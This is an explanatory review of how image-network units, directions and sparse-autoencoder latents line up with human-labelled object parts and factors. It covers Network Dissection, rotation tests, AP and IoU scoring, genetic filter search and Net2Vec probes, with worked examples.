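# How neural network representations align with human-interpretable parts and disentangled factors

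## Parts, factors, units and directions

An artificial neural network for images is a long chain of simple calculations. Its designers fix the order of the calculations, and training on example pictures sets the weights, the millions of numbers that the calculations use. A network trained to tell cars from cats receives pictures labeled "car" or "cat", with no labels for parts such as wheels. Between the picture and the answer, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have repeatedly found that some activations increase when a wheel, a head or a leg is in view.

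It is still unclear how far that correspondence goes. A network might represent "wheel" with one number, spread it over thirty, or use the same number for wheels and something unrelated. The answer matters for interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network computes. If one number tracks wheels, an engineer can check whether a car classifier relies on them. But the number has to track wheels in pictures that nobody hand-picked, and early claims often failed to show this. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, complained that reports of part detectors rested mostly on "casual visual inspection of few images".

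### From a picture to activations

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network slides small filters over this grid. A filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the results at every position, and most designs then replace negative totals with zero. The totals form a new grid, called an activation map, with high values wherever the picture fits the filter's pattern. The next layer runs its filters over all the maps from the layer before it. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012 and which much of the early work studied, has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters.

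A unit is one filter together with its activation map. As Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain, the maps get coarser in deeper layers, while each value's receptive field (the area of the original image that feeds into it) grows. By AlexNet's fifth layer, the receptive field covers most of an object, so a high value there gives only a rough idea of where a part such as a wheel is.

The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. A picture H pixels high and W pixels wide, cut into patches P pixels across, gives HW/P² patches, so a 224-by-224 picture with 16-pixel patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest of the paper's models and 1,280 in the largest. The model adds one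 more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch and from which the model computes its final answer. All 197 vectors then pass through the layers together.

A unit in a transformer is one coordinate of these vectors. Reading the same coordinate off all 196 patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, which researchers can use like an activation map. However, attention mixes information from the entire image in every layer, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. A high value at one patch may therefore partly reflect what is in another.

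A direction is a set of weights, one for each unit in a layer, and its value is the weighted sum of the units' activations. Suppose a layer has three units, with activations 2, 0 and 3 at some position. The direction with weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8 then has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. A single unit is a direction in which only that unit has a nonzero weight. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that networks are fundamentally made of directions, but that single units are often the most convenient directions to look at.

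Some properties need more than one direction. An angle does, because 359 degrees is next to 0 and no single scale of values can put them side by side. Two directions can represent an angle, one for its sine and the other for its cosine. All the combinations of two or more directions make up a subspace. Networks can also cover an angle more crudely, with a family of units that each respond to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues found such families for curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. When they rotated a picture, one unit's response weakened as its neighbour's strengthened, and this continued through the full circle.

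In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey mostly about language models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that whether to expect meaning in single units, rather than in other directions in a layer, depends on the part of the network. Where the network applies a nonlinear step to each unit separately, such as replacing negatives with zero, the individual units are special to the computation. A transformer also has a running total to which each layer adds its output. No such step singles out the coordinates of this total, so a meaningful direction may point anywhere. By that argument, there is more reason to label a convolutional network's filters one at a time than the coordinates of a transformer's running total.

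### Parts and factors

People divide a scene into semantic parts or into factors. A semantic part is a region of an object that people name and can outline. A factor is a property of the scene that can vary while its other properties stay fixed.

In an object such as a car, one part involves several factors and one factor can affect several parts, however a network represents them. A wheel is a part, and its size, spoke pattern, steering angle and colour can each change without the others. Body colour is a factor, and repainting the car changes the door, the bonnet and the roof at once, whereas turning the steering wheel changes only the front wheels. A network with exactly one variable per factor would therefore have nothing that stands for "door", and a network with exactly one variable per part would have nothing that stands for body colour. Neither network would be badly organised, but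 they would fail different tests.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) merged several datasets into one with 1,197 labels, in which a single pixel can have more than one label. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". If a unit is high on that pixel, any of these labels could be the reason, and we need other pictures to tell which.

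Representing factors separately can also lose the information about which ones belong to the same object, a problem that parts mostly avoid. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a hypothetical network with separate variables for colour and shape. A red apple beside a green pear activates red, green, apple and pear, but so does a green apple beside a red pear, so the representation doesn't distinguish the two scenes. Activation maps reduce the problem because a colour and a shape at the same position probably belong together, but a single vector for the whole picture doesn't provide this cue.

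People also easily confuse "is a part of" with "is a kind of". In *SPIN*, a dataset of labelled subparts, Myers-Dean, Reynolds and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two by noting that a Subaru is a kind of car, while a door is part of one. Both relations can make a label narrower, so "wheel" can be narrowed by kind to "alloy wheel" or by part to "spoke". A unit for alloy wheels misses some wheels completely, whereas a unit for spokes finds part of nearly every spoked wheel but always misses the tyre, and the two units can get the same score for matching "wheel".

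Whoever labels the parts chooses the granularity, or how finely to divide them. Myers-Dean and colleagues split 34 kinds of part into 203 kinds of subpart, but left out divisions that a lay person could not place, such as the boundary between the tip and shaft of a tail. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues merged upper arm and lower arm into "arm", so a unit that detected forearms perfectly would have looked like a mediocre arm unit in their test.

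### How labels and units can line up

Alignment is how well the response of a unit or direction matches the presence and location of something people label. It can fail in more than one way, and the table lists the possibilities, using "wheel" as the label.

| Relation | What happens | Visual example |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One unit matches the label | High on wheels, low on everything else |
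| Distributed coding | Several units match it only together | One unit covers wheels seen side-on, another covers wheels seen at an angle |
| Shared unit | One unit responds to several labelled things | High on wheels and also on clock faces |
| Finer than the label | The unit matches a piece or a kind | High on spokes only, or on alloy wheels only |
| Coarser than the label | The unit matches something larger or more general | High on the whole lower half of a car, or on anything round |

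These relations can occur together, as when a shared unit is also part of a distributed code. Which relation applies depends on the labels as well as the network. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found filters that respond to the wheels of both cars and bicycles. Such a filter is a shared unit if the labels are "car wheel" and "bicycle wheel", but the same filter is one-to-one if the only label is "wheel". When experimenters know every factor in advance, they can measure the mismatch. A disentanglement score measures how far each variable captures a single factor, and a completeness score measures how far each factor is captured by a single variable.

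A unit is called polysemantic if it responds to things that seem unrelated to people. The standard example, from Olah and colleagues, is a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They considered whether these share some subtle feature, but the images they generated to activate the unit as strongly as possible showed eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, all separately recognisable. Whether things are unrelated is a human judgement, and Barez and colleagues add a firmer requirement that changing the unit's activation should also alter the network's behaviour for each concept. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units.

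Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo the mixing. An SAE is a small second network trained on the activations of the first. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses a form for vision models that turns an activation vector x into a code z = σ(E(x − b)), where E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and σ is a step that sets most entries to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer, and D is called the dictionary. If only entries 12 and 407 of the code are active, at 3 and 1.5, the rebuilt activation is the offset plus 3 times direction 12 plus 1.5 times direction 407. Training pushes x̂ towards x and keeps z sparse, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of active entries. The code is normally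 longer than x, so there can be more directions than units. Papers often use "feature" for both the direction and its activation, but *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) calls the dictionary vector a feature and the number in the code a feature activation. A plainer word for an entry in the code is "latent".

Latents can fail to match labels in the same ways that units do. Klotz and colleagues give the example of the bird label "striped belly", which might be split between one latent for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the label well alone. Dictionaries also have their own problems, such as splitting (a bigger dictionary breaks a broad latent into narrower ones) and absorption (a broad latent stays at zero on cases where a narrower one activates instead).

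### Scoring the match

Activations are graded and labels are usually yes or no, so most scoring methods first apply a cut-off to the activations. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off separately for each unit, so that only the top 0.5 per cent of its values over all positions and images count as active. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and compare the active region with the labelled one.

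Their measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area in both regions divided by the area in at least one. If a unit is active on 100 pixels and the wheel label covers 80, with 60 in common, the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. They add up the pixels in each area over many pictures before dividing, and they call a unit a detector when its IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each exceed it with an overlap of 8 pixels.

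The cut-off explains part of the low scores. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions and a label fills 5 per cent, their IoU cannot exceed roughly 0.1, even if every active position lies inside the label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even a high IoU would show only that the unit and label occur together, not whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

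Average precision suits a different set-up, in which researchers use a unit's activations to predict where a part is and then check the predictions. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned each peak in an activation map into a box on the picture, ranked the boxes by activation, and counted a box as correct if its IoU with a labelled part was at least 0.4. Suppose the pictures contain three wheels, and a unit's four boxes, from strongest to weakest, are right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second. No box matches the third wheel, so it counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 0.67 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. Wrong boxes lower the score most when the unit is strongly active on them.

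F1 needs no locations, only whether the label applies to each picture. It combines precision, the share of active cases that have the label, with recall, the share of labelled cases in which the unit is active. If 20 of 100 bird photos show a striped belly and a latent is active on 25 photos, 15 of them striped, its precision is 15/25 = 0.6 and its recall is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, which gives 0.67. IoU on the same counts would be 15/30 = 0.5. The numbers differ, but Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove that F1 and IoU always rank the candidates in the same order. (They use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit.)

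They also show the problem with looking only at the pictures that activate a unit most, which may be the most common check. Suppose a unit is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but stays low on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet", but "animal" does just as well by this check because every active picture also shows an animal. IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", because it also counts the three animal pictures on which the unit stayed low.

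In real networks too, a score based only on highly activating inputs can miss that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues took the best labels for units in vision and language models and doubled the number of inputs each label covered by adding random ones. That score did not drop for any unit, but IoU dropped for 99.8 per cent of them. A sound test therefore has to include inputs that should activate the unit only weakly. Olah and colleagues did this for their curve units by testing artificial curves on varied backgrounds, then straight lines and sharp corners, which left the units mostly inactive.

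## Testing single units against labelled object parts

At almost the same time, two groups began counting the units that matched labels instead of inspecting units casually. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took a list of labelled parts and searched AlexNet for filters that could find each one. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead took every unit in a layer and searched a long list of labels for the best match. The first study gave the impression that networks have few part detectors, and the second that they have many meaningful units. The networks in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still run Network Dissection on current ones.

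### A label for every unit

Bau and colleagues took their labels from Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), the merged dataset with 1,197 labels. It has 234 part classes, with an average of 854 example pictures each, and also has labels for objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The merging dropped words for position, so a cat's left front leg and right back leg are both labelled "leg".

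A unit counts as a detector if the top 0.5 per cent of its activations overlap some label with an IoU above 0.04. Many units pass this threshold for several labels, but each is counted only under its highest-scoring one. A unit that scored 0.08 for wheels and 0.07 for clocks would count only as a wheel unit, so the final counts don't show which units match several labels. Bau and colleagues compared layers by counting "unique detectors", the different labels that a layer's units match, so ten dog units add one to this count.

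Zhou and colleagues give the most detailed figures in a table in the longer version of the study. The figures cover an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as kitchens and coasts. The table includes only units for which human raters had accepted some description.

| Layer | All units | Units with an accepted description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
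|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Part units first appear in the third layer and never number more than 17. The last convolutional layer has 16 part units, about 6 per cent of its units, compared with 114 object units.

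The training task probably explains much of that gap. A bed helps identify a bedroom much as a wheel helps identify a car, so detecting whole objects is useful for a network that classifies scenes. Bau and colleagues show examples from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object classes, including a wheel unit and a leg unit. A third unit is labelled "cat", although people who looked at the images that activated it most had described them as animal faces. Some units that people would call part detectors are therefore counted as object detectors.

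Zhou and colleagues also asked raters to check the automatic labels. The raters saw 15 highlighted patches for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. For the 16 part units in conv5, they accepted 75 per cent of the labels from Network Dissection (about 12 units) and 88 per cent of the phrases that other people had written (about 14 units). That is decent agreement, but the patches came from each unit's strongest activations, so the raters did not check what the units respond to at weaker activations.

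Units that each count as one detector also vary widely in quality. The best train detector in ResNet-152, a much deeper network, had an IoU of 0.293, while the best head detector in an AlexNet trained to add colour to grey photographs had an IoU of 0.056.

The labels also depend on the activation cut-off. Zhou and colleagues describe two units whose best labels were "painting" and "horse" at the usual 0.5 per cent cut-off. When they included weaker activations, the best label for both units became "brown". "Horse" was a fair description only of the second unit's strongest activations.

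### Rotating the units

A match between a unit and "wheel" would mean little if almost any direction in the layer matched some label just as well. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave reason to suspect this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They compared the pictures that most activate single units with those that most activate random weighted combinations of units, and judged by eye that both sets were equally meaningful. If they were right, testing single units rather than other combinations is an arbitrary choice.

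Bau and colleagues tested the claim by rotating a layer. A rotation replaces the units with the same number of new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and preserves the lengths of activation vectors and the angles between them. For example, rotating two units with activations a and b by 45 degrees gives the new values (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. If a tracks wheels and b tracks grass, the second new value rises for both. The rotation loses no information, because adding the new values and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives b.

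Bau and colleagues applied a rotation, chosen uniformly at random, to the activations of the 256 units of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on Places205. They then labelled the new units with Broden as before. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer unique detectors than the original. They also tried partial rotations between the original units and the random ones, and the count fell further as the rotation grew. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on a different set of scenes (Places365) and one on ImageNet, and the count fell in both.

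Since a rotation can be undone, later layers could in principle work just as well with the rotated activations. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet that classified Places365 scenes with 50.3 per cent accuracy and froze everything up to the pooled output of the fifth layer. They reset the layers above to random weights and retrained them twice, reaching 51.9 per cent accuracy with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

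AlexNet's units match labels much better than typical directions do, even though later layers don't need this arrangement. Researchers call such a set of directions a preferred basis. The result fits Barez and colleagues' argument, since AlexNet applies a nonlinear step to each unit separately.

The training procedure can weaken the preference. Bau and colleagues trained a variant of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the standard version (50.5 per cent against about 50.0) but had far fewer detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the layer's representation rotate more easily, but they did not test this directly.

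An example from Zhou and colleagues suggests why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random directions. The best unit for "head" in a rotated layer had top pictures that looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the entire dataset was lower than that of the best original unit. A random direction can have a convincing set of top pictures and still match the label poorly on other pictures.

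The rotation test compares single units only with random directions, so it doesn't show that single units are the best directions available. Some combination of units might match "wheel" better than any one unit, and later methods such as Net2Vec search for such combinations by learning a weight for each unit.

### Starting from the parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues allowed combinations of units. They used PASCAL-Part, a dataset of photographs with outlined parts of animals, vehicles and other objects. After removing very small and very rare parts, they had 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, counting a cow's head and a horse's head as different parts. Their main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to detect the objects in PASCAL photographs.

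The test was deliberately easy. The network received one object at a time, cropped and stretched to a standard size, so responses to the background did not count against a filter. The network had also trained on these photographs. If filters still failed to detect parts, the test's difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

They also adjusted the box each filter produced, because receptive fields deep in the network are large squares that fit a cow's torso badly and its tail worse. For every pair of filter and part, they trained a regression, a simple formula that turns each peak in the activation map into a better-fitting box. It uses the position of the peak and the nine activations at and around it to predict the box's position, width and height.

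The regression raised the average precision (AP) of the best single fifth-layer filter for each part from 6.1 to 19.0 per cent, averaged over the 105 parts. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues argue that a filter should count as detecting a part if it responds at a consistent place relative to that part, which seems reasonable for a cat's ear or a cow's muzzle.

For large parts, though, a high AP is weak evidence that a filter represents the part, because the regression may account for most of the score. Filters in AlexNet's first layer respond to edges and colours in tiny patches, yet with the regression, the best of them had an AP of 43.1 for cow torsos and 73.0 for bottle bodies. Without it, first-layer filters scored zero on cow torsos. In a picture cropped to a single cow, the torso is nearly always in about the same place, so the regression can turn almost any peak into a passable box.

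### One filter or many

To test whether several filters together detect a part, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues pooled the boxes from a set of filters and scored them together. A layer of 256 filters has too many possible sets to try them all, so they used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It started with 200 random sets of about five filters each. In each of 100 rounds, it scored the sets by AP, favoured the better ones, mixed their members and made a few random changes.

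The search chose about 19 filters per part on average, and mean AP rose from 19.0 to 24.2. Using all 256 filters gave only 9.2, because most of them added false alarms. AP varied widely between parts, as the results for the fifth layer show.

| Part | AP of best single filter | AP of chosen set | Filters in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Person's hair | 30.6 | 30.6 | 1 |
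| Cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Horse's leg | 23.4 | 33.0 | 14 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Aeroplane's body | 29.3 | 46.3 | 49 |
| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |

The search for the best combination of filters selected only one for human heads. For cow heads, it selected 34, which together did much better than the best single filter. This is distributed coding, and the filters in a set seem to cover different appearances of the part. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead combined the same number of individually best filters, mean AP was only 18.8. These filters tended to respond to the same views, so adding them brought more false alarms and few new detections. Of the filters that the search selected, 57 per cent were not among the individual best.

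The 34 filters chosen for cow heads are not a measure of how many the part needs, because the search maximised AP without penalising large sets. In the second layer, it chose 45 filters for cow torsos that scored no better than the best single filter. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran the search ten times for car wheels, AP stayed at about 39.4, while the size of the set varied around an average of 16. The gain in AP, which was 17.1 points for cow heads, is therefore better evidence of distributed coding than the number of filters.

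Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as detected if its chosen set of filters reached an AP of 30 per cent, a threshold they call generous, and 34 of the 105 parts passed. For 71 parts, the set found more than half of all instances, ignoring false alarms. Many parts thus have filters that usually respond to them but also respond to plenty of other things. Someone who looks only at pictures of wheels will miss a wheel filter's responses to other things.

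### What people called the filters

PASCAL-Part leaves out many parts, such as car door handles, so a filter that responds to door handles would have looked useless in the box test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore also had two expert annotators name what the filters respond to. For each of the 256 filters in the fifth layer and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten pictures with the highest activations. If the highlighted regions showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it. For the one kind of object that both annotators labelled, they chose the same type of answer 79 per cent of the time.

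For a typical kind of object, 7 per cent of filters (about 18) responded to a part. Another 3 per cent responded to backgrounds such as grass or road, and 10 per cent to something else, often a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together. The annotators could not identify a theme for 78 per cent of the filters.

Even so, the annotators named 59 of the 105 labelled parts, compared with 34 found by the box test. They also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, including five bicycle parts (the frame, hub, spokes, tyre and tube). With 18 filters for each of 16 kinds of object, there were 288 matches across 88 parts, an average of about three filters per named part.

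The two counts mostly agree on the parts they both cover. Of the 34 parts that passed the box test, 24 also appeared in the human study. Four of the missing ten were animal torsos, for which the annotators preferred narrower words like "back" and "belly". Another four were sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are hardly parts. These eight disagreements are more about granularity and naming than about the filters.

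Some filters, such as those for wheels, responded to the same part in different kinds of object, but others responded to different parts. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may track some property that people don't notice. All three parts are at the bottom of an object and touch the ground, so they might share such a property, but the study didn't test this. The filter is coarser than the labels if the parts do share a property, and polysemantic if they don't.

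### Which parts get filters

The filters detected large parts better than small ones. The correlation between a part's size relative to its object and the AP of its chosen filters was 0.7. For example, AP was 72.3 for horse torsos and 6.6 for horse ears. Some of this difference may come from the regression, which helps most when a part fills a predictable share of the picture.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues thought that a part's usefulness for recognizing an object also affected how good its filters were. To measure usefulness, they set the part's pixels to zero and recorded how far the network's score for the correct object fell. The outline of the blacked-out region stayed visible, so the network could still get some information about the part's shape. By this measure, wheels were the most important part for recognizing bicycles, and windows were the most important for buses. More important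 parts also tended to have better filters, with a correlation of 0.65.

This effect is hard to separate from size, because blacking out a bigger part also does more damage (a correlation of 0.87). If the relationships are roughly linear, the three correlations together imply that among parts of equal size, the correlation between usefulness and AP drops from 0.65 to about 0.1. The better evidence for usefulness comes from a few exceptions, such as bicycle wheels, motorbike wheels and human heads, which take up only about a fifth of the object but have an AP of around 60 and are parts the network relies on heavily.

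Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also removed filters one at a time, by setting each filter's activation map to zero, and measured the average fall in the score for each kind of object. On average, only nine of the 256 filters had a clear effect on any one kind. Removing those nine together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, whereas removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8.

Part filters make up 40 per cent of the small group of filters that matter most for a class, but only 7 per cent of all filters. Another 30 per cent of the influential filters respond to other nameable things, mostly pieces or groups of parts, and the annotators could see no theme in 18 per cent. So the network uses part filters, but anyone who starts with the most important filters will overestimate how common they are. Later work, including *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural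 Network* (2020), extends these removal experiments to newer classifiers and to networks that generate images.

The training task and data also affect how well filters detect parts. Sets of fifth-layer filters reached a mean AP of 24.2 in an AlexNet trained to detect objects, 23.2 in one trained only to classify ImageNet pictures, and 18.1 in one trained on scenes. Part filters thus emerge without any training on where objects are, but less so when the network is trained to recognise scenes. An AlexNet trained on the PASCAL photographs without ImageNet pretraining reached only 18.2, probably because there were too few pictures to train it well. The deeper VGG16 reached 26.1 after training on object detection. With ImageNet training alone it reached 22.1, slightly below the matching AlexNet, so depth by itself didn't produce better part filters.

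### Why the two studies look so different

Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in networks trained on ImageNet, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that scene training made part detection worse. Both results can be true, because most of the extra detectors in scene networks are for whole objects, which Gonzalez-Garcia's PASCAL-Part study didn't count.

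Most of the remaining difference comes from how strict the tests are. If a label covers 5 per cent of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, the unit passes Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04 when about 42 per cent of its active area falls on the label. It can therefore pass even if more than half of its strongest activations are outside the label and it misses 96 per cent of the labelled area. An AP of 30 per cent is much harder to reach, because missed instances and strong false alarms both lower it. The same unit could easily count as a wheel detector under Network Dissection and fail the AP test.

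Looking only at top pictures is more lenient still. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use this to explain why human annotators found 59 of the labelled parts and the box test only 34. The annotators saw ten pictures for each filter and object class, while the box test covered every instance and penalised false alarms.

The way parts are labelled can raise or lower a unit's score. Broden has a single label for "head", while PASCAL-Part has a separate one for each animal. A unit that responds perfectly to cow heads and nothing else would fail as a head detector in Broden if cows made up under 4 per cent of the labelled head area, but it would get a perfect score in the PASCAL-Part study. A unit that responds to heads in general does well in both, because the PASCAL-Part study tests it on one kind of animal at a time. Neither study distinguishes left from right, so a filter that responds only to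 the left front wheel of a car looks like a wheel filter that misses most wheels.

Some units match things that neither dataset labels. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which has no label in Broden, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than Broden's labels. They also say that their method cannot detect a group of units that jointly represents something. For cow heads, the method would therefore miss most of what the genetic search found.

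In both studies, the count depends on the network, the label set and the threshold, so "16 part units" and "34 parts out of 105" are not estimates of the same quantity.

### Newer networks

Researchers have since applied Network Dissection to much newer designs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether a unit keeps its label when the pictures change. They drew random samples from the picture collection, allowing repeats, and relabelled each unit on every sample. On average, a unit's most common label came up in 79.2 per cent of samples for ResNet50, 91.3 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and only 27.8 per cent for ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022. In ConvNeXt, it took about seven labels per unit to cover 90 per cent of the samples.

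A single label for a ConvNeXt unit is therefore weak evidence about that unit, since another sample of pictures would often have produced a different label. The high figure for the transformer shows that its labels are repeatable, but they may still be poor matches. A unit that matches "wheel" badly and everything else slightly worse will also keep the label "wheel" every time.

Yan and colleagues also calculate how far a measured IoU can be from its true value. If each picture counts as one case, the error for a given label is, with 95 per cent confidence, at most √(ln 40 / (2n)), where n is the number of pictures in which the unit is active or the label applies. For 1,000 such pictures this is about 0.043, slightly more than Network Dissection's threshold. Actual errors are usually smaller than this worst-case bound, but a match that only just passes the threshold on a rare part is still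 somewhat doubtful.

Longer training may shift units from parts towards whole objects. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compares two versions of ResNet50 and finds that the more extensively trained one has a larger share of its labelled units for animals and a smaller share for animal parts. The comparison covers only one pair of networks, though, and counts units with an alignment as low as 0.025.

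Other recent work labels units without using images with outlined parts. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the units of vision transformers with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a separate model trained on images and text to match a unit's activations to words from a list. This works with any images and a word list of any length. But the method matches activations to words for the whole image, so it can't easily tell a wheel unit from a car unit if the wheels are always on cars. Some units also get no label, because the paper sets a minimum score on the grounds that not every unit has a clear meaning.

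Several methods now search for a logical formula to describe a unit, rather than a single label. For example, a unit that responds to wheels and clock faces could get the label "wheel or clock". *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that the usual search can miss the best formula because it keeps only a few promising ones at each step. The paper replaces it with a search that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU.

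Network Dissection can label any direction that yields an activation map, not only single units. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses it to name directions learned without labels. The paper also separates two roles that a single unit seems to combine, using one direction to detect whether a wheel is present at some position and another to change the activations as if there were more or less wheel there. The best direction for detecting a part may therefore be the wrong one to change the activations along when testing how the network uses that part.

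Researchers can also find part-like groups in a transformer without examining single units. In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) sort the patch vectors of ViT-B/16 into groups, each defined by a learned direction. Without using part labels, they train the groups so that their maps alone can predict whether the network will choose a given class. For "school bus", they found groups that they named wheels, window rows, dark glass, yellow panels, and roof signs and lights, and another for the road underneath. The wheel group also appeared in 78 per cent of pictures of other road vehicles, but in under 1 per cent of random pictures of other things. Like AlexNet's wheel filters, it seems to stand for wheels in general, although picking them out here takes a direction across all 768 coordinates.

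## Probes that combine many units to find one part

The genetic search over AlexNet's filters could only include or exclude each filter. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) learned a weight for every filter in a layer, so some filters can count more than others, and some can count as evidence against the part. These weights form a probe, a small model that learns to predict a label from a frozen network's activations.

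### From filters to a mask

Fong and Vedaldi mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They took their labels from Broden, which has outlines for 682 of the concepts they used. For each filter k they set a cut-off, Tₖ, in the same way as Network Dissection. At each position, a filter then counts as 1 if it is above its cut-off and 0 otherwise. The probe multiplies these ones and zeros by the learned weights, adds them up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

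M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here x is the picture, Aₖ(x) is filter k's activation map, wₖ is its weight, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A position belongs to the predicted region if M is above 0.5, which happens when the weighted sum is above zero.

Suppose a wheel probe gives a weight of 1.2 to a filter for tyres, 0.5 to a filter for round shapes and −0.8 to a filter for headlights. On a wheel, the first two filters are active, so the sum is 1.7 and M is 0.85. On a round headlight, the last two filters are active, so the sum is −0.3 and M is 0.43. The probe marks the wheel and leaves out the headlight, although the round-shape filter is active on both.

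For comparison, Fong and Vedaldi picked the single filter with the highest IoU on the training pictures and scored both the filter and the probe on other pictures. Training and scoring for a concept used only pictures that contain it. A wheel probe is therefore penalized for responding to a clock face only if the picture also contains a wheel. The segmentation score measures how well the probe locates a wheel in pictures known to contain one.

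Fong and Vedaldi also trained classification probes, which decide only whether a concept appears anywhere in a picture. These probes average each filter's activations over all positions, then weight the averages. Fong and Vedaldi tested them on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept.

### How many filters a part needs

In the fifth convolutional layer, the learned combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts in segmentation and 88.1 per cent in classification. The best combination can't do worse on the training pictures, because a single filter is one of the possible combinations. When the learned combination did worse on new pictures, the cause was usually too little data or a very small target. Of the 133 concepts for which it did worse in classification, 103 had at most 20 positive training examples. These failures are therefore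 poor evidence that some concepts are encoded in a single filter.

To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi trained new probes on only the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative. Part segmentation worked best with about 8 of the layer's 256 filters, compared with 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification needed more filters, and its performance levelled off at about 50 for most kinds of concept but at about 15 for scenes.

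The figure of 8 is rough because Fong and Vedaldi doubled the number of filters at each step, testing 4, 8 and 16 but nothing in between. Part segmentation also got worse beyond 8, even though a probe could have given the extra filters a weight of zero. They attribute the decline to less stable training, so a better training procedure might have made use of more filters. The figure is also an average over parts, which can hide large differences like the one the genetic search found between human heads (one filter) and cow heads (34).

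The combinations also work on more ordinary pictures. The best single filter for "dog" scored zero on many dog pictures, often because none of its activations passed the cut-off. The combination of filters produced recognisable dog masks even on pictures where it had some of its lowest nonzero scores.

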